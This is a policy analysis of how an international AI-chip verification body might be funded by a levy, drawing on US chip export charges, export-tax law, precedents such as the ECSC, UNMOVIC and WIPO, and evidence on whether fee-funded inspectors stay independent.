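The US government has already charged for some AI chip sales, at a rate far above what a verification body would need. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China in return for export licences. Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue* reported critics' worry that allies would be harder to persuade to restrict exports if Washington was selling permission. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute told Fortune (2025) that the payment was a tax, whatever the government called it, and that he didn't expect the arrangement to last.

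Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said later that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia also warned investors that paying could expose it to lawsuits. The charge seems to have raised very little. A summary of Nvidia's November 2025 filing lists only about $50 million of H20 revenue under the licences (Game Industry Library, 2025), and 15 per cent of that is $7.5 million.

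In December 2025 Trump announced a similar arrangement for the more powerful H200, with a charge of 25 per cent. The government turned the charge into a tariff by changing the chips' route. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but since January 2026 the Commerce Department has required chips bound for China to pass through the United States for independent testing, and Customs charges the 25 per cent when they arrive. Trump cited Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security.

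By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Approved chips may go unsold, but Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to October 2026. A 25 per cent charge on those sales would come to $600 million, more than the cost of a year of permanent inspectors at 100 sites. The actual amount may be lower because customs charges the tariff on the value declared at import.

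On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Nvidia has not explained the halt, which came despite American approval (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). China had also been restricting imports of the H200 to encourage its companies to buy domestic chips. A charge that may have raised hundreds of millions of dollars in one quarter could therefore raise nothing in the next, even though no treaty had capped production. A worldwide levy would be much steadier than one on a single disputed trade route, but its revenue would still be at risk if it depended on sales that two governments could stop.

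The legality of the charge is unsettled. Dong argues that it breaks the Export Control Reform Act, which bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. She says that collecting the payment at customs instead of the licensing office doesn't change what it is for. She also argues that the president cannot raise general revenue without Congress. The Congressional Research Service says only that both the use of Section 232 and the charge's compatibility with the fee ban are debatable. Supporters of the tariff could reply that it might apply to some chips that stay in the United States, and that it wouldn't apply to chips made there and sold to China.

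In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, but it contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorise duties. The contrast helps the government, although it doesn't settle whether Section 232 covers a tariff aimed at exports.

Few of the companies directly affected have much reason to sue, because the government could refuse the licences if they won. Dong thinks rival chipmakers, cloud providers and states that lose tax revenue could bring cases instead. As of March 2026, the only lawsuit the Congressional Research Service described came from two Nvidia shareholders in Delaware, who asked for company records but not for an end to the charge.

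### Legal limits on a levy

The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court reads this broadly and has struck down taxes on export shipping documents and on the insurance of export cargo, because both burdened the act of exporting. But it has allowed taxes that fall on exporters and everyone else alike, such as a tax on net income.

A chip levy would therefore be safer if it charged every AI chip at the same rate, whether the buyer was in Texas or Singapore. A stock fee on chips in American data centres would be safer still, since those chips aren't being exported. It is less clear whether the ban on export taxes covers chips made in Taiwan and shipped straight to a foreign buyer. Dong notes that some cases apply the ban only to goods that leave from the United States, but that the Supreme Court has not ruled directly on this.

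The ban has an exception for user fees, which pay for a service the government provides. A court is less likely to accept a charge as a user fee if it depends on the value or quantity of the goods, or if it doesn't roughly match the exporter's use of the service. A percentage of the sale price has both problems. Billing each large data centre for its own inspectors, about $3.2 million a year per site in the earlier estimate, would fit the exception much better. But the inspectors would work for an international organisation rather than the government, so a court might not extend the exception to them.

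Congress would have to pass the levy, because the executive cannot create a tax. Congress would also need either to keep the levy separate from export licences or to change the ban on licence fees.

Trade law has a similar rule. Article VIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, limits charges connected with importing or exporting to the approximate cost of the services provided. In 1988 a panel found that an American customs fee broke this rule because it rose with the value of the goods, so importers of expensive goods paid more than their processing cost. A levy of 0.12 per cent collected at the border would have the same defect. It would come to about $3.6 million on a shipment of 100,000 H100s worth $3.1 billion, far more than it costs to clear the shipment through customs.

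Many governments have promised not to charge tariffs on semiconductors, so calling the levy a tariff would not help much. It would be easier for each country to collect it as an internal tax, which trade law generally allows if domestic and imported chips are taxed at the same rate. Members could also invoke the trade agreement's national security exception, but other governments might contest this if the levy's purpose was to raise money.

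The American political objection to international levies predates AI chips. In January 1996 the UN was short of money, and only 94 of its 185 members had paid their regular contributions for the previous year in full. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali suggested several new sources of income, including levies on currency trading and fossil fuels. He said one advantage would be that the UN was no longer "under the daily financial will of the Member States". The State Department rejected the idea within days. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Taxation and the United Nations* (2002) records the main argument against it, that a UN with its own taxes would be independent of its members and closer to a world government. A supporter of a chip levy would see some of that independence as a reason to adopt one.

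Congress responded with a law that barred certain voluntary contributions to the UN if it imposed a tax on any American person or company. The president also had to certify that the UN was not trying to impose one. Congress renewed the restriction every year through fiscal year 2002. A separate law in 1999 made repayment of American arrears depend on a certificate that neither the UN nor any of its specialised or affiliated agencies had imposed a tax or fee on an American, or formally promoted one since October 1996. These conditions may have changed since 2002, so a treaty's drafters would have to check them, and Congress could easily pass new ones.

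The objection is still strong enough to stop a treaty. Trump's threat of sanctions blocked a 2025 vote on a UN charge on ships' emissions (The Straits Times, *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*). By 3 December 2026, governments were poised to delay the start of the charge from 2027 to 2029 (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*).

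A verification body outside the UN might not be covered by the 1990s laws, though "affiliated" could be read to include an organisation that reported to the UN, as the IAEA does. The legally safest design would be for Congress to impose the levy, collect it through the Treasury and send the proceeds to the body as the American contribution, so that no international organisation would be taxing an American company. But the inspectors would have to wait for the US government to release the money, as the IAEA's do now.

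## International bodies already paid from levies and fees

Some industries have paid international bodies without the money passing through a national treasury. Coal and steel companies paid the European Coal and Steel Community for 45 years. Iraq's oil exports paid for the UN weapons inspectors assigned to that country, the closest precedent for funding arms inspectors from a commodity. Oil importers, developers of carbon-credit projects and patent applicants have paid three other bodies. All five bodies raised enough money in good years, but governments kept control in other ways, such as setting the rate, approving the budget or closing the body down. Airline-ticket levies for global health are a looser parallel, because national governments collect them.

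### The European Coal and Steel Community

In 1952 West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg put their coal and steel industries under a High Authority that was independent of their governments. It could borrow money, lend it to companies and tax coal and steel output. De Feo (2015), in *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU*, calls this levy "a genuine European tax". The levy paid for the Authority's staff, research and help for workers who had lost their jobs, and built up a guarantee fund.

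According to Maufort's *The resources of the ECSC*, the ECSC treaty capped the levy at 1 per cent unless two-thirds of the Council, which represented the member governments, agreed to more. *High Authority Decision No 3-52 ECSC (23 December 1952)* started the levy at 0.3 per cent in January 1953 and raised it by 0.2 points every two months to 0.9 per cent, the highest rate it ever reached. *Changes in the ECSC levy rate (1953–2002)*, from the University of Luxembourg's CVCE archive, shows the rate falling to 0.2 per cent by 1962 and staying between 0.29 and 0.31 per cent from 1967 to 1991.

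The Authority charged companies a fixed amount per tonne, which it calculated by applying the levy percentage to an average value for each product. A steelmaker therefore couldn't lower its bill by charging less for steel and more for delivery. The Authority's rules, which CVCE reproduces, deducted the coal that went into making steel, so that nobody paid twice on the same coal.

The charge per tonne could still change with prices. Hansard (1988), the official record of the British parliament, gives the charge on British coal as 2.19 pence a tonne in 1973 and 3.31 pence in 1975, although the rate stayed at 0.29 percent. A weaker pound may explain part of the rise.

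A levy on AI chips could use the same method, with a standard value per H100-equivalent that the verification body updated every year. Alphabet would then pay as much on a chip it made for itself as another company paid on an equivalent Nvidia chip. Unlike a fixed fee, the charge would also fall as computing got cheaper.

The Authority's levy office needed only what it called a "very small staff". By the end of 1952 the Authority had identified 574 mining companies and 434 iron and steel companies, and it appointed 20 banks to take their payments. Companies reported each site's output by the 20th of the following month. Late payers owed an extra 1 per cent for each month of delay, and the treaty allowed penalties of up to 5 per cent a quarter. An IAEA member, by contrast, can fall almost two years behind on its contributions without penalty.

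Companies paid $43.0 million in the first 13 months of the ECSC levy. CVCE's *The ECSC levy (1 January 1953 to 31 January 1954)* (2013) puts the German companies' share at 47 per cent and the French companies' share, including the Saar, at 30 per cent. Companies from two countries therefore supplied more than three-quarters of the money, a larger share than the United States and China together contribute to the IAEA. But the West German government couldn't cause a shortage by paying late, because it never handled the money.

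Income from a single country could still drop suddenly. According to Hansard, the levy on British coal raised £11.0 million in 1983, £10.0 million in 1984 and only £4.0 million in 1985, probably because of the miners' strike that ended that March. It raised £11.0 million again in 1986. The Community could absorb the drop because it also taxed steel and other countries' coal.

#### How free the levy made the High Authority

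The Authority could set any rate up to 1 per cent without asking governments, but De Feo found that in practice it always consulted the Council. In 1955 it cut the levy with the Council's agreement but without telling the Assembly, the Community's parliament, whose members accused it of giving up its independence. From 1957 it consulted the Assembly too, and in 1961 it lowered the rate to 0.30 per cent, the figure the Assembly's budget committee wanted.

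The legal power to raise the rate was also hard to use in a slump. The Community's 1978 budget had a deficit of about 32 million units of account, a currency measure that roughly tracked the dollar. The European Commission, which had by then replaced the High Authority, could have closed the gap on its own authority by raising the levy from 0.29 to 0.38 per cent. But steel was in crisis, and the European Parliament, successor to the Assembly, unanimously opposed an increase. Member states instead agreed to make a special contribution of 32 million units. De Feo concludes that the Council regained some power over the budget this way, and Parliament complained repeatedly that the arrangement endangered the Community's financial autonomy.

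Chip companies could make the same argument if a treaty cut their output. Doubling the levy on each chip would add little to the price, as the earlier arithmetic shows, but a company that had just lost half its sales would probably still object.

In 1976 and 1977 Parliament asked the Commission to charge companies when they sold their products instead of when they made them, or to collect the levy a few months later. The Commission refused because a delay might have made it harder for the Community to borrow.

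From 1963 the High Authority balanced its books over several years, so a surplus in one year could cover a shortfall in another. The Community also wound down in an orderly way. The Commission cut the levy rate by 0.02 percentage points a year from 1992, to 0.17 per cent in 1997, and then to zero in January 1998. It judged that the money in hand would last until the treaty expired in July 2002. In the decision setting the zero rate, which CVCE reproduces, the Commission estimated that each 0.01 per cent would have raised about ECU 5.7 million. Keeping the 1997 rate would therefore have raised about ECU 98 million a year. When the treaty ended, governments put the remaining assets into a fund for coal and steel research.

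### UN weapons inspectors in Iraq

In December 1999 the UN Security Council created the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) to check that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq was under sanctions and could sell oil only through the UN's oil-for-food programme, which kept the proceeds in UN-controlled accounts. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme, which ran the scheme, gives the split as 72 per cent for humanitarian supplies, 25 per cent for war reparations, 2.2 per cent for the UN's own costs and 0.8 per cent for weapons inspection. The Security Council set these shares, and Iraq had no vote.

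Iraq exported oil worth $65 billion between December 1996 and November 2003, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Oil-for-Food Programme Status of Funds* (2003). If the inspection share was 0.8 per cent throughout, it came to about $520 million. Part of this money went to the IAEA's team in Iraq and to UNMOVIC's predecessor, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM).

The income varied widely. Scoop's *UN's humanitarian effort in Iraq suffers severe budget gap* reports that oil exports fell from an average of more than 2 million barrels a day in 2000 to under 1 million by September 2002. Humanitarian work suffered, but the inspectors had more money than they could spend.

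#### Staff

UNSCOM had borrowed much of its staff from governments. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), its former deputy head says he was seconded from the US State Department. UNMOVIC's staff worked for the UN instead, and oil money paid their salaries, partly so that no government could use them as spies. This was the levy's clearest benefit, because an inspectorate that cannot pay salaries has to accept people whose governments pay them, and it may not know whom they report to.

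UNMOVIC also kept a reserve of trained experts. Some years after UNMOVIC left Iraq, the Arms Control Association counted 383 people on the roster, only 33 of whom were among the 60 staff in New York. UNMOVIC had arrangements with 11 laboratories and a budget of about $12 million a year. An AI verification body could keep a similar roster of data-centre engineers for challenge inspections. A roster would help less with round-the-clock posts, which need people all year.

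Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) reports that they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them never inspected before, by the time the UN withdrew them on 17 March 2003. UNMOVIC reported no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes, but added that Iraq's declarations had not settled the open questions.

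That report suited neither Iraq, whose oil had paid for the inspections, nor the United States, which had by then invaded Iraq to disarm it. This suggests that the money didn't bias the inspectors, although Iraq could not have cut it off anyway. But secure funding did not protect UNMOVIC's access. After the invasion, the United States and its allies searched for weapons with their own team, the Iraq Survey Group.

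#### The surplus

Disarmament Diplomacy warned after the invasion that UNMOVIC might decline as its experts left and the oil money ran out. Oil-for-food ended in November 2003, but Annan (2005), in *Letter dated 20 June 2005 from the Secretary-General*, put the balance of UNMOVIC's account at $345.9 million at the end of 2004, enough for almost 29 years at $12 million a year. The 0.8 per cent share was not based on the cost of inspections, and it kept accumulating for nearly three years in which Iraq admitted no UNMOVIC inspectors.

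Much of this money then went to other purposes, with the Security Council's approval:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | $200 million | Development Fund for Iraq |
| June 2005 | $20.3 million | Iraq's dues to the UN |
| 2005 | Over $2 million | Iraq's arrears to the IAEA |
| 2006 | $40 million | Buildings for Iraq's diplomats in New York |
| May 2007 | €1.85 million | Iraq's arrears to the UN Industrial Development Organization |
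| May 2007 | $0.7 million | Iraq's dues to the UN |

A United Nations (2005) press release shows that the Council met for five minutes to approve the June 2005 transfers. UN News' *At Iraq's request, Security Council transfers funds to nuclear watchdog agency* describes the payment to the IAEA, which used one inspectorate's savings to settle a bill owed to another. The United Nations' *Report of the Board of Auditors* (2007) records that the $40 million was for a new building and for renovating the mission and the ambassador's residence. By May 2007 the balance was $66.4 million, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Transfer of Funds from Escrow Account of Monitoring Body* (2007). About three-quarters of the 2004 balance had gone to purposes other than inspection.

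#### The end

The new Iraqi government was impatient at spending $1 million a month on UNMOVIC when nobody had found any weapons, the Washington Times (2005) reported. In April 2007 Iraq's foreign minister asked the Security Council to end the inspectorate's mandate and return its remaining funds to Iraq. The Council did both on 29 June 2007. Fourteen members voted in favour and Russia abstained, because UNMOVIC had never certified that the Iraq file should be closed. Its acting head, Demetrius Perricos, told the Council that it would have to accept a "residue of uncertainty". UNMOVIC's inspectors had not been able to visit Iraq since the invasion (Arms Control Association, *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC*).

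UNMOVIC had enough money for another five years when it closed, so lack of funds was not the cause. Iraq already had good reasons to want the mandate ended, and the refund of unspent money gave it another, because each month of inspection used up $1 million that it could otherwise have got back. An AI treaty that returned unspent levy money to the inspected countries would give them the same incentive to end inspections.

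### The oil pollution funds

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay for damage from tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance does not cover it all. Under the 1992 convention that governs the main fund, any company or other body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year must contribute. Member governments report how much oil each contributor received, and the secretariat in London bills contributors directly.

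Member states vote in the fund's assembly each year on how much to collect, based on expected claims. Each company's bill depends on the tonnage it received. The income varies with spills, but it follows the fund's costs far more closely than UNMOVIC's 0.8 per cent did. If the assembly of an AI body set the levy this way, a new threshold that doubled the number of sites to inspect would raise the rate.

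A company that pays late owes interest, and the fund's director must try to recover the debt, in court if necessary. The assembly can let the director drop a claim against an insolvent company. The company's government doesn't have to pay instead, unless it has chosen to accept that obligation.

The fund has more trouble with governments, because it can't bill a company that a government hasn't reported. A state that fails to submit its report is liable for any loss this causes, and members have agreed to delay compensation to public authorities in states whose reports are long overdue. A chip register would reduce this problem, because the foundry's records would show chips that a government had failed to report. The AI body couldn't delay compensation as a sanction, though, because it wouldn't pay any.

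The funds' independence has not been tested much. They compensate coastal victims and do not judge whether a government has broken a treaty, so oil companies have little reason to stop paying because of the funds' findings.

### The Clean Development Mechanism

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, rich countries could meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. The Clean Development Mechanism's executive board approved the projects and issued the credits, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide. Developers paid an administrative fee of 10 US cents for each of the first 15,000 credits a project earned in a year, and 20 cents for each one after that. The protocol's member states set these rates.

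Credits sold for more than €20 in 2008 and less than €1 by the end of 2012, after supply outgrew demand and the European Union restricted which credits its companies could use. The board's fee per credit did not depend on the price, but its income fell because many developers stopped asking for credits. A project that earned 15,000 credits a year could sell them for €300,000 at €20 each, but for only €7,500 at 50 cents. An independent auditor had to check the emissions first, which could cost more than €7,500. The board drew on reserves from the boom years and cut its spending.

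Revenue from a flat fee per AI chip would also fall if buyers stopped buying. When developers left the carbon market, the board had fewer projects to approve and could shrink, but chip inspectors would have as much work as before.

The board earned fees only when it approved projects and issued credits, so it lost income when it refused them. A verification body that charged a fee for each new chip would similarly gain from higher chip production, which would be a conflict of interest if it also advised governments on where to set the cap.

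### The World Intellectual Property Organization

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, gets more than nine-tenths of its income from fees. Most of that comes from inventors and companies that use its system to apply for patents in many countries at once. The basic fee has long been 1,330 Swiss francs for an application of up to 30 pages, with large discounts for applicants from poorer countries. Applications have risen in most years, with small falls in 2009 and 2023.

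Member states still control WIPO. They set the fees, approve a programme and budget every two years, and decide how large a reserve to keep. Countries whose companies file the most patents have an interest in low fees, while poorer members want WIPO to spend more on technical help. The fees do make it harder for any one member to cause a cash shortage, because state contributions are a very small part of WIPO's income. WIPO would lose little if its largest contributor stopped paying, whereas the OPCW had to suspend work in 2026 when one member did not pay in full.

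Applicants choose to pay WIPO because they get more time to decide where to seek patents and less paperwork in the meantime. The only benefit a data-centre owner gets from inspection is permission to operate, so a chip levy would have to be compulsory.

Few organisations earn as much from fees as WIPO does. Curl notes that the International Organization for Standardization received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on the sale of its standards, and that the International Telecommunication Union got 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget from activities such as selling publications and processing radio filings. He estimates that an AI body could earn about $10 million a year by auditing 45 leading AI companies at roughly $200,000 each. That would cover about a quarter of the cost of a chip register with spot checks, the cheapest arrangement estimated earlier.

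### The five compared

| Body | Who paid | Rate | Who set it | How steady | What governments controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community | Coal and steel companies | Up to 0.9% of a standard value | The High Authority, up to 1% | Steady, but a deficit in 1978 | Consulted on every rate; rescued the 1978 budget |
| UNMOVIC | Iraq, through its oil sales | 0.8% of oil revenue | Security Council | Far above costs, then nothing after 2003 | The reserve and the mandate |
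| Oil pollution funds | Large receivers of oil by sea | Varies each year, by tonne | Member states | Follows expected claims | The yearly total; reports of who owes |
| Clean Development Mechanism | Project developers | 10 to 20 US cents a credit | Member states | Boom, then collapse from 2012 | The fee and the rules |
| WIPO | Mostly patent applicants | Fee per application | Member states | Rises in most years | Fees, budget and reserve |

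### What carries over to AI chips

A chip levy should be easier to collect than the coal levy was. The High Authority dealt with 1,008 companies in 1953, using paper returns and 20 banks, whereas a few chip sellers would pay most of a chip levy. An AI treaty could also copy the monthly returns, the surcharge for each month of delay and the oil funds' right to sue, which depends on each member state making the levy enforceable in its own courts.

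The Community's ceiling is also worth copying, so that companies and legislatures know the most a levy could ever charge. For chips it could be lower than 1 per cent. A limit of 0.5 per cent on Nvidia's current data-centre sales would allow up to $2.15 billion a year, which is more than full monitoring would cost. Within that limit, the body could reset the rate each year to match its budget and avoid a surplus like UNMOVIC's.

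The verification body would still need a reserve, and the treaty should state what the reserve is for. Money from UNMOVIC's account went to diplomatic buildings because the Security Council could approve any use for it. The treaty should also name who gets the money if the body closes, excluding the countries under inspection and the chip companies. Another inspectorate, such as the IAEA, would be a reasonable choice, though legislators might object to American chip buyers funding nuclear inspections.

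When British coal output collapsed, the European Coal and Steel Community could still collect levies from steelmakers and from mines in other countries. An AI body funded by a chip levy would have few other companies to collect from if Nvidia's sales collapsed.

The political setting would also be different for an AI verification body. Iraq paid for its own inspectors because it had lost a war and the Security Council controlled its oil income. The United States and China would have to agree to a levy on their own companies, and either could veto a Council resolution imposing one. The six governments that founded the Coal and Steel Community did agree to a levy, but they were trying to make another war among themselves impossible, and they accepted a court that could enforce the treaty. None of the five bodies used levy money to inspect a major power.

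Curl describes a possible compromise. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, bills member states according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization bills them according to their share of trade. An AI body could bill each state for the H100-equivalents in its data centres. Congress might accept this more easily, since no American company would pay an international organisation. The bills would also grow with the number of chips to inspect. But national treasuries would again provide the money, and they could pay late.

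## Whether levy money makes inspectors independent or captured

If chip companies paid the verification body directly, no government could hold up its funding by paying late. But the inspectors' salaries would come from the companies that profit most from the chips under inspection. This arrangement is more likely to make inspectors independent if no single payer can stop the money, no payer can influence which sites they visit or what they check, and the body doesn't gain from a particular finding or level of chip production.

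State contributions have a mixed record on independence. The IAEA and the OPCW both ran short of cash in 2026 because large members paid late, so one payer can clearly withhold much of the funding. Large payers also hold down the budget, and donors influence which equipment and projects the IAEA can afford. But neither organisation has a direct financial interest in what it finds. The IAEA's assessed income would be the same whether it cleared Iran or accused it, and whether the world built fifty new reactors or none.

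### The case for independence

Under assessed contributions, the US Congress would have to release money every year for inspectors working in American data centres, and China's government would have to do the same for inspectors in Chinese ones. Either could punish an unwelcome report by withholding the money without admitting why, whereas a levy would remain due until someone repealed it.

A levy would also weaken the case for zero budget growth. A government that votes for a larger IAEA budget has to pay its share of the increase. Under a levy, chip buyers would pay instead, so finance ministries would lose their usual reason to refuse. In The Korea Times, Carlson and Tilemann ask governments to assess the IAEA's funding needs "on their merits", which is easier for a diplomat whose ministry isn't paying. Governments with large chip industries would still have a reason to keep the budget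 small, though a weaker one.

Curl gives the US Federal Reserve as an extreme example of self-funding, since it is funded entirely by interest on the assets it owns. Congress does not vote on its budget, which makes it harder for politicians to punish the Fed over interest rates. However, the Fed can create the money it uses to buy assets, and no inspectorate could do that.

### How the money could still stop

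A government can withhold a levy it collects just as it can withhold its dues, and the levy collected by the United States could be most of the body's income. Having companies pay the body directly would not remove this risk, because Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon are all American and the US government could order them to stop paying. The body would then have little income beyond what Chinese chipmakers paid. Alphabet and Amazon would also be funding the inspectors who checked their own data centres.

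Even fewer companies make the chips than sell them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* counts TSMC's 90 per cent share of the most advanced AI chips as an advantage, because verification would need the cooperation of only a few companies. But that concentration is a weakness for funding, because a blockade of Taiwan would cut off the supply of most new chips, and so most of the income from a levy on them. This could happen just when governments might be most anxious about what their rivals were doing with existing chips.

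Nvidia would have little reason to fight the levy itself. At 0.1 per cent, it would cost the company about $430 million a year at its current data-centre sales. A treaty that halved those sales would cost it about $215 billion a year in revenue, or 500 times as much. Nvidia would therefore lobby over the production cap however the inspectors were paid. The levy would also let it threaten to withhold payment, but that threat would be serious only if it could keep selling chips without paying. Legally barring data centres from installing chips until the levy had been paid would prevent that.

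### A stake in chip output

The production levy described earlier, $89 on each of 5 million new chips a year, raises about $450 million. Suppose one factory makes a million of those chips, and its managers start keeping inspectors away from part of the production line. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a plant that the body cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The body would therefore lose $89 million a year if its inspectors reported that they couldn't monitor this plant, and nothing if they decided that their access was good enough. The $89 million is a fifth of the body's income and would pay for nearly 300 employees at $300,000 each, including overhead.

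The inspectors in this example might well report the problem anyway, especially if it were obvious. The money would matter more in doubtful cases, where their managers, without being bribed or threatened, could sincerely persuade themselves that partial access was enough.

How much the body would lose depends on how the treaty sets the charge. If the treaty set a fixed yearly fee of $22 on each installed chip, closing the factory would cost the body about $22 million in the first year and $88 million by the fourth. If the secretariat instead recalculated the production levy every year by dividing the budget by the number of new chips, the levy would rise from $89 to about $111 and the body would lose nothing.

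A verification body that kept the fines violators paid could also gain from accusing people, and governments could dismiss its findings as fundraising. The treaty should send fines elsewhere or use them to reduce the next year's levy.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on inspectors who are paid by those they inspect comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the plant hired and paid.

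Plants could choose a lenient auditor, even though the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

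The researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

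Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 80 per cent. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under the two systems, so choosing more honest auditors can't explain it.

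The experiment does not show how much the central pool contributed, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. They argue that each change depended on the others. A flat fee without repeat checks would leave room for bribes. Repeat checks would do little without random assignment, because auditors would still want a reputation for leniency to win their next contract.

The pool was not a levy either, because the researchers raised the money themselves and plants under the new system paid nothing towards their audits. A chip levy would still have the pool's advantage that no site's payment depended on its own report. But payers are harder to separate from inspectors when one company provides most of the money. The separation would be weaker still if the body billed each data centre for its own inspectors, the design that might best fit the American rules on user fees. Even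 then, unlike plants under Gujarat's old system, the data centre could not choose its inspectors or bargain over their pay.

International inspectors are employees, so they don't compete for customers as audit firms do. The nearest equivalent to shopping for an auditor would be a treaty that let governments reject individual inspectors. A government could then reject the thorough ones.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could act on an honest report. It could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off, and it kept the harshest penalties for the worst polluters. This probably explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up most. Nobody could do the same to the United States or China. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an AI body could get accurate reports than that the reports would change a powerful state's behavior.

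Repeat checks would be cheap to adopt. If a second team repeated 20 per cent of the registry arrangement's 400 yearly visits, the extra 80 visits would cost $2 million, or $2.4 million with overhead. That would add about 6 per cent to the $42 million budget.

### The American nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its money from the companies it regulates, but its income does not depend on what it finds. Congress first sets the Commission's budget, and the Commission must then recover about 100 per cent of it in fees, except for certain activities excluded by law. The table shows the calculation for 2026 from the Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

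| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Budget set by Congress | 971.5 |
| Less excluded activities | −152.6 |
| Less a billing adjustment | −0.1 |
| Total to recover in fees | 818.8 |
| Less fees for specific services, such as licensing and inspections | −188.2 |
| Left to recover in annual fees | 630.6 |
| Share owed by operating power reactors | 527.6 |
| Annual fee for each of 95 reactors | 5.554 |

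Closing a reactor for good need not reduce the Commission's fee income, because it could spread the same cost over the other 94, each of which would pay about $59,000 more. Prolonging an inspection would not raise its income either. It charges $337 an hour for staff time, but the more it expects to bill by the hour, the less it collects in annual fees.

Licensees also pay on time. The Commission expected only $4.5 million, or 0.7 per cent, of its 2026 annual-fee invoices to remain unpaid at the end of the year. The IAEA's unpaid contributions at the end of 2025 equalled about 28 per cent of its regular budget. A company that needs a licence to operate has a better reason to pay promptly than a government that risks losing its vote after two years of arrears.

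Fee income has not freed the Commission from the government, though. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for fixed deadlines for its decisions, enforced by fixed caps on fees. The Commission introduced the caps in 2026 for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. It says they will make costs predictable and encourage efficiency. They could also discourage a long review of a difficult design, because the applicant would stop paying once fees reached the cap, even if the work was unfinished.

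The Commission also expected to have 121 fewer full-time posts working directly on its programmes than in 2025, a fall of 7 per cent, although its budget rose by $27.4 million. It attributes the fall mainly to resignations, including those under a federal programme that paid employees to leave.

An AI body could use almost the same calculation, with computing capacity in place of reactors, but the political setting would be harder to copy. The Commission regulates companies under national law, and Congress, which controls its budget, does not run the reactors. At an AI body, the governments voting on the budget would include those under inspection. The American case is therefore good evidence that an inspector can collect fees without gaining a stake in the outcome, but it offers little evidence that fees would protect the inspector from a hostile government.

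### Drug-company fees and approval deadlines

Payers can also influence an agency by bargaining over what it does in return for their money. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, and the agency has agreed to deadlines for reviewing their drugs. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported in 2008 that the FDA promised to decide on 90 per cent of new drug applications within 10 months. Fees paid for about half of the $680 million it would spend on reviews that year. American Action Forum's *Primer* credits the fee agreements with faster, more predictable reviews and better monitoring of drugs after approval.

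Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, examined whether the deadlines led to worse decisions. Of 88 drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 other drugs. He originally reported 14 and 3 per cent, but revised the figures after the FDA pointed out mistakes. He said the agency's own records had errors too. The revised percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections can change the result noticeably.

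A later study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that FDA decisions pile up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then have more safety problems. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had replied to Carpenter in 2008, disputed the findings. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reported on a separate study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 that also linked approval near a deadline to more safety problems.

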